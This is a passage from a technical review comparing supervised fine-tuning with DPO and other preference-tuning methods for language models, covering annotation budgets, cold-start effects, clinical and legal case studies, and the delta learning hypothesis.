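
Training settings may explain some of SFT's advantage with small budgets. Every run went through its data twice in batches of 16, so 100 pairs produced only about 13 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also ten times lower for DPO than for SFT. Low rates are common for DPO, but 13 small updates can hardly change a model. In OpenAI's tutorial, 400 pairs produced 100 updates. A developer with a few hundred pairs could train for longer than Raghavendra and colleagues did, so their threshold of 1,000 examples is only a rough guide.

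### The cold-start problem

Preference tuning did worst when it started from a base model, which Raghavendra and colleagues call the cold-start problem. On the smaller models it brought little or no improvement on any task. With enough preference pairs, the 8B model got better at summaries and at following instructions, but improved only modestly in maths.

A few demonstrations fix much of the weakness of training with DPO alone. With 10,000 examples in total, using 1,000 for SFT and the rest for DPO improved results on maths benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15–20% compared with using them all for DPO. Instruction following improved more gradually.

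In one test problem, a pair of boots costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200 without showing any steps. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it wrote a numbered list of steps but repeated the same wrong line five times. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, it set out its steps clearly but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them, and got $94. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations and DPO on 9,000 pairs, it set out its steps just as clearly and got $104.

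Raghavendra and colleagues checked answers to 50 problems by hand and saw the same pattern. The base model often replied with a word or a phrase, although its prompt asked for numbered steps. After training on preference pairs alone, it attempted some reasoning but rambled, averaging 568 characters per answer compared with 457 in the training data. When it was trained on 1,000 demonstrations before the pairs, its answers averaged 446 characters and followed the requested format.

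They attribute this to the same thing that made a lower beta helpful in maths, the distance between a base model's usual answers and worked solutions. The formula for the ideal model shows roughly how much this distance matters. Suppose the base model includes its working in one answer out of 1,000, and that all worked answers get one reward and all bare answers another. For the tuned model to include its working half the time, the odds have to rise by a factor of 999, so the two rewards have to differ by β × log 999. With beta at 0.1, the difference is 0.69, which means that people prefer the worked answer 67% of the time. With beta at 0.5, it is 3.45, and people have to prefer the worked answer 97% of the time.

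If a little SFT has already taught the model to show its working, the reference model does so too, and the trained model doesn't need to diverge from it to do the same. Raghavendra adds in *Disentangling Post training performance from data* that the weaker signal from preference pairs can then improve accuracy instead of teaching the format.

Since lowering beta helped only slightly, this is probably not the whole explanation. The way Raghavendra and colleagues made the maths pairs may explain more. They sampled several answers to each problem from a Llama model that had already gone through SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, and used GPT-4o to score the answers for correctness and format. In most pairs, therefore, both answers probably showed their working. Such pairs can teach a model which working is right, but hardly teach it to show its working at all. The maths runs with "no" demonstrations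 also relied on those 1,000, which the budget leaves out.

The choice of method matters too. Raghavendra and colleagues saw a similar cold start with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked as good or bad. But Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) got a different result in *Insights into Alignment*, which tested the base model Mistral 7B on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks scored by GPT-4. DPO did poorly without SFT, while KTO and another method, CPO, did about as well without it as with it. CPO's success is not very surprising, because its loss includes the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answers and so treats them as demonstrations. KTO has no such term, but it may have done better than in Raghavendra and colleagues' tests because conversation requires a less unusual format than numbered maths steps.

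### What a thousand dollars buys

So far, every example has counted the same, whatever it cost. At two of the published prices for human work, $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a preference pair, a developer with $1,000 can buy 1,000 demonstrations, about 1,490 pairs, or 250 demonstrations and about 1,120 pairs.

If she starts from a base model, the 1,490 pairs are probably the worst way to spend her budget because of the cold-start problem. She could reduce that problem by first running SFT on the chosen answers, which requires no extra annotation. Reusing prompts in both stages hurt performance in Raghavendra and colleagues' early experiments, but it would probably still be better than skipping SFT.

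The other two options are harder to choose between. Both contain between 1,000 and 1,400 examples, roughly where the best split starts to change. She doesn't have to decide at the start, because both plans include at least 250 demonstrations. She can buy those, run SFT and read what the model writes. If it still gets the format wrong, she probably needs more demonstrations. If the format is right but the answers vary in quality, she can spend the remaining $750 on having people compare the model's own answers.

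Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the price ratio for maths and instruction following. The table below applies their ratios to the $1,000 budget and keeps the price of a comparison at $0.67.

| Price of a demonstration relative to a comparison | Price of a demonstration | Everything on demonstrations | A quarter on demonstrations, the rest on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | $6.70 | 149 | 37 and 1,119 pairs |
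| 5:1 | $3.35 | 298 | 74 and 1,119 pairs |
| 2:1 | $1.34 | 746 | 186 and 1,119 pairs |
| 1:1 | $0.67 | 1,492 | 373 and 1,119 pairs |
| 1:5 | $0.13 | 7,462 | 1,865 and 1,119 pairs |

For most of these ratios, spending more on pairs after some initial SFT worked better. Demonstrations were the better buy only when the budget was small or when a demonstration cost much less than a comparison. A ratio of 1:5 could apply to a company with an archive of good customer-service replies, which can use them as demonstrations for almost nothing but would have to pay someone to compare new replies. A ratio of 10:1 could apply when a specialist needs ten minutes to write an answer and one minute to choose between two, as might happen in some clinical tasks. At that ratio, a quarter of the budget buys only 37 demonstrations, fewer than the 100 in the smallest cold-start test, so it would be safer to spend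 a larger share on them.

Ordinary human annotation falls near the middle of the table. Raghavendra and colleagues say that writing an answer costs one to two times as much as comparing two answers, but the human prices they cite give 0.75 to 1.5 times, so writing can be cheaper.

The exact split between demonstrations and preferences may not matter much with larger budgets. Wang and colleagues extended the experiment to newer models and to sizes up to 14B. With at least 5,000 examples, on most tasks, 55% to 75% of the range of possible splits came within 10% of the best result. This is partly because the threshold is loose. If a model trained with the best split solves 70% of maths problems, a split that gives 63% counts as within 10%. And when training hardly improves a model, as with Qwen2.5 7B on helpfulness, every split looks nearly optimal.

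With a stricter tolerance of 5%, dividing the budget in half missed the target 40% to 80% of the time in the three settings they checked. They suggest trying five splits on the smallest model of the same family and choosing the midpoint of the range that works well. This found a split within 5% of the best for the larger model in 94% of cases. They estimate that the search costs about $2 in computing for 10,000 examples. However, the five splits include one with only demonstrations and one with only pairs, so the developer first needs 10,000 of each, which cost $16,700 at the human prices above. The procedure helps someone who already has the data or can find a similar public dataset, but not someone deciding what to buy first.

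Wang and colleagues found that results below 5,000 examples were so noisy that the ranking of the splits could change from one budget to the next, and they left this range out of their main analysis. This range includes the threshold of 1,000 examples and matters most to a developer with little data. Even the smallest budget that Raghavendra and colleagues tested, 100 examples, is more than most people would supply for a model of their own writing.

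### Whether SFT needs a large dataset

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that SFT does not need a very large dataset, although the case for preference tuning often assumes it does. Zhou, Liu and colleagues trained a 65B base model on 1,000 demonstrations and no preference data. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They rated its answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, and 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The model also did better than the same base model trained on 52,000 demonstrations from another project.

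The 1,000 demonstrations took a lot of work. Zhou and colleagues selected 750 of them from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, mostly by filtering for popularity, length or style. They took 50 from an existing dataset and wrote the last 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, a process they describe as laborious. In tests with a 7B model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind helped little.

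To explain why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If this is right, a developer who wants a particular style needs only a small set of good demonstrations.

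Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, consider this an over-simplification at best. They ran SFT on base models with growing numbers of demonstrations and measured accuracy on benchmarks for maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P rose with the number of demonstrations D roughly as a power law:

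P ∝ D^(1/b)

Under such a law, every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 5, the factor would be about 1.15, so a model that scored 40% would reach 46% after one doubling and 53% after two. Each improvement takes twice as many new demonstrations as the one before, but the score keeps rising past 1,000 demonstrations.

They also sorted the models' mistakes in maths and multi-step questions. About 100 demonstrations produced most of the improvement in format, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as more demonstrations were added. The hypothesis therefore holds up well for style but badly for accuracy.

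In another test, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 maths demonstrations. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's only 0.24%. Its choices evidently depended more on whether an answer read like a good assistant's than on whether it was right. On the questions with several steps, however, it preferred the more accurate model.

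This weakens the evidence from LIMA, which consists mostly of such votes. It also affects *Balancing the Budget*, where GPT-4o judged two of the four tasks. A preference for a chatty style matters less for helpfulness than for maths, but the maths and instruction-following results are still more reliable.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is still disputed. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* supports it by showing that examples and hints in a prompt can get a base model to answer much as a tuned assistant would. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the superficial part of what tuning adds to a model. That part was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but fell short in maths and truthfulness. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to vague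 terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities".

The developer can decide based on her goal without settling this argument. If she wants a format or a tone, a few hundred careful demonstrations may be all she needs, and the comparison with a huge supervised dataset is misleading. If she wants accuracy, SFT alone will keep requiring more demonstrations, and preference pairs can reduce the number she needs.

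### Starting from an instruction-tuned model

*Balancing the Budget* starts from base models. Instruction-tuned models already answer in a sensible format, so they should mostly avoid the cold-start problem. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on GSM8K. SFT used the dataset's reference solutions, while DPO used pairs of the model's own answers to the training problems, without SFT first. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved.

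| Model size | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 |

The 3B model's scores are low because it often put its answers in the wrong format. With more lenient marking, it solved 62.9% of the problems before any training.

DPO improved all four models, so it didn't need SFT first. SFT did as well or better up to 3B, but DPO was clearly ahead at 7B. One likely reason is that a demonstration helps only if it is better than what the model would already write. The 7B model already solved three quarters of the problems, so it may have had little left to learn from the reference solutions, but it could still learn which of its own answers were better from preference pairs. Strict marking of formatting also lowered the SFT model's measured accuracy by about four percentage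 points, but this is only about half of DPO's lead.

The reversal is of interest because companies use models more like the larger ones, but it comes from one task and effectively from single runs at 7B. Li also tried the 1.5B models on MATH, a harder benchmark, and SFT and the preference methods all scored within about half a percentage point of one another. Li didn't vary the amount of data or its price, so the results can't show where the threshold of 1,000 examples would move.

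Saeidi and colleagues give some idea of how many preference pairs are useful once a model can already hold a conversation. They started from a Mistral model that had gone through SFT on UltraChat's 200,000 conversations, then tried different amounts of UltraFeedback, which has about 63,000 pairs. DPO and the three other methods they tested all got their best MT-Bench scores with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. These are small preference datasets, but the model had already been trained on a very large supervised one.

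With less data, the results for preference tuning are not encouraging. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a small model that learned to write sonnets from 131 examples. DPO on 97 pairs made from the same sonnets then improved its score by only 0.19 points on chrF, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference text. Using 325 pairs did not improve the score, perhaps because they covered only 65 different prompts.

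*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) includes the comparison missing from OpenAI's tutorial, using one set of preference pairs to train models to fill gaps in code. SFT on the chosen answers alone did as well as ORPO, which also used the rejected ones, while DPO performed very badly. A model filling a gap has to stop in the right place, and DPO can favour answers that run on too long. The pairs contained carefully selected difficult cases, so the chosen answers were unusually good demonstrations. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), curated demonstrations again brought a large improvement. Adding curated preference pairs seemed to help a little more, but 448 judgements were not enough to be sure.

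### Online methods

Raghavendra and colleagues tested only offline methods, which use a fixed dataset. Online methods reward answers that the model writes during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did with GPT-2. In Li's tests, an online method brought the 1.5B model to 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. Wang and colleagues also tested an online method, and again a wide range of splits worked nearly as well as the best, although the results varied somewhat more.

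Studies agree less about how much SFT should come first. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, recommend a brief round of SFT followed by a larger share of online training. In their DNA task, a small model's accuracy on familiar kinds of problem rose from 68% to about 90% as they repeated the SFT data up to 16 times. On unfamiliar kinds, accuracy peaked at around 73% after two to four passes, then fell back to about 68% with more. For mathematical reasoning, *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) instead advises continuing SFT until it stops helping, because switching too early limited the final scores.

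The computation needed to generate answers during online training complicates the choice further. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) divides a budget of computation instead of annotation. SFT alone again beat reinforcement learning alone when the budget was small. But for a given level of pretraining, a larger fine-tuning budget shifted the best split towards SFT, the opposite of what Raghavendra and colleagues found for annotation.

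Most of these online experiments had an easy source of rewards, such as a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem. No such program can check whether a reply has the right tone, so a developer who wanted to train for tone online would need a reward model or an AI judge. She would still have to collect comparisons to train the reward model.

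## Specialising a model for clinical tasks

A doctor's time is expensive, so a hospital adapting a model needs to get as much as possible out of every label. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO on four clinical tasks, using fewer than 5,000 training examples for each. Adding DPO required almost no extra work from doctors and improved most of the results on triage, exam questions and summaries, but it did not improve results on a simple classification task. However, the data only partly support Savage and colleagues' explanation for this pattern.

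### Five tasks and two small models

Savage and colleagues started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which they call "base" models. For each task, they ran SFT, picked the version that did best on a small development set, and then ran DPO on it with the same prompts and chosen answers. Every DPO result therefore also depends on a full set of demonstrations.

In the simple classification task, the models had to recognise possible urinary tract infections. The rule requires both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. GPT-4 wrote the cases, and three doctors corrected them and made them more varied. A doctor's diagnosis was the chosen answer, and the other diagnosis was the rejected one.

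For triage, the models classified patients' messages to Stanford clinics as urgent or non-urgent, and as needing a reply from a physician or a medical assistant. Savage labelled 2,400 messages alone, and the team left out those that were ambiguous or needed no reply. The rejected answer was again the label the doctor didn't pick.

The clinical reasoning task used multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, rewritten as open questions. The chosen answer came from the answer key, and the rejected one was a wrong option picked at random. The last task was to summarise hospital discharge notes in two or three sentences. GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries, and the much weaker Llama 2 7B wrote the rejected ones.

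An earlier version of the paper, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), includes a fifth task that the journal version leaves out. The models had to tell apart three causes of low blood sodium using three laboratory values. The case texts differed only in these numbers, and a doctor's diagnosis was the chosen answer.

The table gives three scores for each model: before tuning, after SFT, and after both SFT and DPO. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Doctors graded the exam answers, and GPT-4 rated the summaries from 1 to 5.

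| Task | Training examples | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection (F1) | 300 | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Low sodium (F1) | 700 | 0.18 → 0.18 → 0.27 | 0.18 → 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Triage, who replies (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.58 → 0.66 |
| Triage, urgency (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Exam questions (% correct) | 4,095 | 7 → 28 → 36 | 22 → 33 → 40 |
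| Summaries (1 to 5) | 4,500 | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |

The journal paper is inconsistent about Mistral's SFT score for choosing who replies, which its abstract gives as 0.52 instead of 0.58.

In triage and classification, one decision by a doctor provides both the demonstration and the preference pair, so DPO adds only computing time. For the infection task, 1,000 training steps took about 50 minutes with DPO and 20 with SFT.

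Testing can take more of doctors' time than training. The exam questions came with an answer key, so nobody had to label the training data. But at least two doctors graded every test answer, which comes to nearly 5,000 grades for 410 questions and six versions of the models.

### Whether a clear rule makes the difference

Savage and colleagues conclude that SFT is enough for tasks with a clear rule, but that DPO helps with tasks that need judgement. They suggest that SFT strengthens simple associations between words and answers, and that DPO lets a model recognise more complex patterns because it also shows the model wrong answers.

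The scores seem to fit this quite well, though the tasks also differ in other ways. DPO improved seven of the eight results on triage, exam questions and summaries, and made no statistically significant difference on the two tasks with clear rules.

After SFT, both models made only a handful of mistakes on the infection cases, so DPO had little left to correct. The sodium task also has a clear rule, but SFT failed completely on it. The three diagnoses were equally common, so a model that always gave the same one would get an F1 of about 0.17, if the score averages the three equally. The models scored 0.16 and 0.18 after SFT, which suggests that they had learned nothing from the numbers and couldn't apply the rule.

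The tasks on which DPO helped also had the most data. DPO brought no clear benefit with 300 or 700 examples, but usually helped with 1,300 or more. Raghavendra and colleagues found a similar threshold of about 1,000 examples, so the amount of data may matter more than the kind of task. Training on only 300 triage messages would have helped to show which matters more.

Rejected answers are especially unlikely to deepen a model's understanding of triage, because each triage question has only two possible answers. Once a model learns that a physician should reply to a message, the rejected answer "medical assistant" adds no information. DPO must therefore have made better use of the same labels.

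One possible reason is that DPO continues to strengthen the model's choice after the SFT loss has nearly reached zero. Suppose a model gives the right label a probability of 70% after SFT, and further training raises this to 99%. The SFT loss falls from 0.36 to 0.01, leaving almost nothing to gain. With two labels and a beta of 0.1, the DPO loss falls only from 0.69 to 0.52, so training continues to strengthen the choice. It is unclear whether this explains the better results on new messages, but the explanation doesn't require the model to understand them more deeply.

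DPO also had more chances to succeed. Savage and colleagues tried four learning rates for both methods and three values of beta for DPO, which allows up to twelve combinations for DPO and four for SFT. They continued SFT until its validation error levelled off, so training for longer might not have closed the gap. A second round of SFT with as many attempts as DPO would have been a fairer comparison.

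### New facts and choices among known answers

A hospital might want a model to learn something new, such as the dose of a recently approved drug. Or it might want the model to choose the answer the hospital's doctors would give from among those the model can already produce. Preference pairs are much better suited to the second goal. The chosen answer can contain a new fact, but DPO, unlike SFT, doesn't necessarily make that answer more probable.

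The triage pairs contain no new medical facts. The models could already produce either label, and the pairs indicated which one Savage would choose. The infection pairs did much the same for a diagnosis.

The exam pairs are less clear-cut because their chosen answers name correct diagnoses and treatments. But the models had already seen those answers during SFT, and DPO added only the wrong options. The further improvement of seven or eight percentage points from DPO therefore probably came mostly from learning to rule out plausible mistakes. Some of the earlier improvement from SFT may have come from learning how to answer an open exam question rather than from medical knowledge.

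The preference pairs trained the models to favour GPT-4's writing over Llama 2's, and no clinician chose between the summaries. GPT-4 then graded the results, so the gains from DPO, 0.13 and 0.10 points on a five-point scale, may partly show that the models had learned to write more like GPT-4.

*Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem in medical models that read images. When the chosen answers are reference texts, DPO rewards their style and gives little weight to the medical phrases. The paper proposes correcting only the clinical errors in the model's own answer, so that both answers in a pair have the same style.

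Other medical studies also suggest that training on preferences or rewards mostly helps a model choose better. *MedLLM* (2026) applied DPO to a very small model (0.1 billion parameters). The gap in probability between right and wrong answers widened sharply, but accuracy changed little. This can happen when the right answer was already more probable, because widening the gap then doesn't change which answer the model chooses. In *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), reinforcement learning made models' medical reasoning more factually accurate, mainly by steering them away from lines of reasoning that contained false statements.

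### Learning from a model's own mistakes

Dentists' notes are a good test of whether SFT is enough when the rules are clear. In *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026) trained models to find 19 kinds of information in these notes, such as medications, allergies and how often a patient flosses. Each kind has a written definition. The notes are confidential, so the team used models small enough to run inside the institution.

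Four dentists annotated 200 notes for training. Another 1,000 annotated notes were used only for the final test, so once again most of the expert work went into evaluation. Chuang and colleagues ran SFT on the training notes and collected the resulting models' mistakes. They used each mistake as a rejected answer and the dentists' annotation as the chosen one, so creating the preference pairs took no further expert time.

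They applied DPO only to the five models that had reached an F1 score above 0.6 after SFT:

| Model | Untuned | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.780 | 0.730 | 0.864 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.620 | 0.759 | 0.806 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.429 | 0.666 | 0.714 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.624 | 0.604 | 0.020 |

SFT raised the largest Qwen model's recall from 76% to 90% but lowered its precision from 80% to 62%. After DPO, precision was 95% and recall was 79%. The SFT data may have caused some of the added false positives, because they contained three sentences without the relevant information for every sentence with it, while in some real notes the ratio is about 167 to one.

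Gemma had the opposite problem. After DPO, 91% of its findings were right, but it found only 1% of the items. Training on pairs that mostly penalise false findings can teach a model to report almost nothing, although Chuang and colleagues don't establish that this was the cause. They used the same training settings for every model, and different settings might have prevented this.

DPO clearly helped four of the five models on a task with written definitions. This suggests that a developer deciding whether to use DPO should look at the mistakes left after SFT instead of asking whether the task has a clear rule. If the model keeps making the same kind of mistake but can also produce the right answer, preference pairs made from those mistakes are worth trying.

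Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found that the choice of rejected answers mattered. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, they compared nine versions of DPO with SFT on two models that answer questions about medical images. For each model, they drew 10,000 examples from its original training data. SFT raised the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-Med, from 38.7% to 41.0%, while the DPO versions reached between 39.0% and 42.0%. The other model showed a similar pattern. Much of the benefit of DPO may therefore have come from more training.

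Accuracy does not measure how serious a model's errors are. Experts checked 40 of LLaVA-Med's image captions and found severe misreadings in 33. After SFT, 34 had severe misreadings. One version of DPO reduced the number to 20 but increased the number of minor errors.

Kim and colleagues then built another 10,000 pairs, the same number as before, but each targeted a specific, common misreading. For example, GPT-4o changed "right" to "left" in a correct answer and kept the other clinical details. DPO on these pairs raised accuracy to 45.5%, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier version.

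### A large gain in law

The biggest advantage over SFT comes from a legal study. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model on 2,540 pairs, of which 940 were about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The legal pairs started from 100 questions written by experts. Four AI models answered each question using retrieved passages. Another model labelled the answers, following rules to prefer those that the passages supported, or a refusal when the necessary passage was missing.

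The untuned model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in 56.4% of new legal pairs, where guessing would give 50%. SFT on the chosen answers raised this to 58.3%, and DPO raised it to 91.7%. On more general pairs, SFT reached 60.3% and DPO 72.7%.

This shows that DPO is much better than SFT at making a model rank answers, which Franzone and colleagues wanted because they were building reward models. They didn't test whether it also makes the model write better legal answers. The test they used measures almost exactly what DPO, unlike SFT, trains a model to do.

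The SFT model may also have had an unnecessary disadvantage. Its loss covered the whole training text, including the question and the retrieved passages, so the answer was often only a small part of what it learned to predict. Training also had a 1,024-token limit, which may have cut off some answers that came after long passages.

Some of what the legal model learned carried over to another country. On yes-or-no questions about US housing law, the untuned model almost always chose "yes", so it was right on every question whose answer was "yes" and on only 0.3% of those whose answer was "no". After DPO, its accuracy was 60.7% on the "yes" questions and 74.2% on the "no" questions. On US bar exam questions, which require more complex legal reasoning, accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error. The preference pairs seem to have taught the model more about checking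 an answer against the evidence than about legal reasoning.

### Whether clinicians' preferences are a good target

A model can also learn what clinicians prefer without becoming safer. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blinded comparisons between answers from 13 models and also rated answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The paper concludes that their preferences are a poor guide to safety. A hospital that collects comparisons should therefore ask clinicians about dangerous errors separately.

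Automatic scores can also be misleadingly high. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning scored well on automatic measures. But doctors who compared its answers with those of an SFT model and the original treatment plans, without knowing which was which, chose the SFT model's answers 51.2% of the time and the reinforcement learning model's only 26.2%. This is a good reason to have clinicians read the final answers, but it isn't evidence against DPO, because the reinforcement learning model didn't learn from preference pairs.

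Clinicians can also explain what makes an answer good instead of only choosing between answers. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), doctors corrected AI-written grading criteria for 7,034 preference examples. The researchers then condensed these criteria into 119 general principles, so doctors don't have to review all new training data. A model trained this way scored 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult test of answers to health questions, ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. The initial work took a lot of doctors' time, but other developers can reuse the principles.

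## Learning from pairs in which both answers are weak

In most of the clinical pairs, the chosen answer was good enough to serve as a demonstration, but many developers have no answers that good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that preference tuning can still help them, because a model can learn from the difference between a poor answer and a worse one. In their main experiment, pairs written by two small models improved a larger model about as much as pairs built with far stronger models. The data could be weaker and cheaper, but the main datasets still contained at least 100,000 pairs.

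### The hypothesis and a first test

Write μ(x, y) for the quality of answer y to prompt x, on whatever measure the developer cares about. In every pair the chosen answer is better than the rejected one, so μ(x, y_w) > μ(x, y_l). The difference between them is the delta. According to the hypothesis, there are natural pairs for which two further things are true:

- The chosen answer is no better than what the model already writes, so SFT on it makes the model worse or at best doesn't help.
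- Preference tuning on the pair makes the model better than the chosen answer.

This says only that such pairs exist. It doesn't promise that every difference in quality is useful.

To test this, Geng and colleagues removed from the UltraFeedback dataset all answers from models that people rate roughly equal to or above Llama 3.2 3B. The best remaining model was Vicuna 33B, an open model from 2023. They then trained two instruction-tuned Llama models on the remaining data. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

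| Model | Before training | After SFT on the chosen answers | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO improved the 8B model by only 0.6 points, but SFT on the chosen answers from the same pairs lowered its score by 7.8 points, presumably because the model learned to imitate answers worse than its own.

Geng and colleagues also tried pairs in which the model being trained had written the chosen answer, so that answer could not be better than the model's own. Llama 3.1 8B and a 3B model from the same family answered 50,000 prompts, and the 8B model's answer was always the chosen one. DPO raised the 8B model's average to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. DPO with the labels reversed also lowered it, to 63.2. These differences are small, but all are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

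### Matching data from much stronger models

The main experiment used Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published their data and training methods. To make the preference data, the developers had strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, answer about 271,000 prompts, and then had GPT-4o score the answers. The scoring cost around $10,000.

Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, an 8B model that had been through SFT but not preference tuning. They replaced the answers with new ones, using Qwen2.5 3B to write every chosen answer and Qwen2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one. After removing duplicate prompts, they had 264,806 pairs. They counted the larger model's answer as the better one without having the answers judged. GPT-4o later labelled the same pairs, and its labels matched theirs 80.5% of the time.

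The starting model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. DPO on the new pairs raised this to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. The 0.4-point lead means little, especially since Geng and colleagues reported the best of five random seeds, following the Tülu 3 team's own practice. But even matching the original data is impressive, because writing the new answers took only about 6% of the computation.

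The 3B model was weaker than the starting model only in some areas. It averaged 57.5, slightly more than the starting model, and scored twice as high on the MATH benchmark (63.1% against 31.2%), so the trained model's improvement on MATH, to 42.6%, could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. Instruction following is better evidence that weak answers can help, because the 3B model scored 64.0 and the starting model 71.3, yet training raised the score to 78.6. Pairs from Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.5B also helped, raising the average by 2.1 points, although the 1.5B model was 11.4 points worse than the starting model.

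Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. Results improved as the quality gap between the two models grew, then levelled off at a gap of about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Once the chosen answers were about as good as the starting model's own, making them better hardly helped. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model did better than SFT on answers from the 72B model, though the starting model had already had SFT on strong data and may have had little to gain from more.

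Two later papers also found that the gap matters. In tests with 2,000 pairs, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) found that the gap between the two answers' scores mattered much more than whether both answers were good or both bad. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that, for reasoning tasks, widening the gap between the two writers kept improving results on unfamiliar kinds of problem after results on familiar ones had levelled off.

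### Why two poor teachers can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method of sorting inputs into two classes. Each classifier can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and θ*, the arrow of the perfect classifier. A student classifier learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, θ_c, to those of a less accurate teacher, θ_r. On average, each update moves the student along θ_c − θ_r, where all arrows have length one. The part of this movement that points towards the perfect classifier is

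θ* · (θ_c − θ_r) = cos(angle between θ* and θ_c) − cos(angle between θ* and θ_r)

This is positive whenever θ_c is the more accurate teacher, even if both teachers are worse than the student.

The teachers' errors also move the student away from the correct direction, which does the most harm when they reinforce errors the student already makes. In a space with many dimensions, however, random errors are almost always nearly unrelated. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student that is 80% accurate and two teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

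The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If the teachers' errors in this example are also unrelated to each other, the student can reach only about 80.2% accuracy. After that the sideways movement outweighs the progress, and accuracy falls towards 57%, below both teachers, if training continues indefinitely. The student could gain much more if the teachers made similar errors, because subtracting one teacher from the other would cancel those errors. Two models from the same family may well make similar errors, but language models are far more complicated than logistic regression, so this is only a plausible explanation of the Tülu 3 result.

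### From three headings to eighty-one

Training can also push a model too far in the intended direction. Geng and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B to include bold section headings in its answers, and it wrote 5.9 on average. They then trained it on 16,384 examples with known numbers of headings.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with two headings | 2.9 |
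| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with nine headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three headings | 6.1 |

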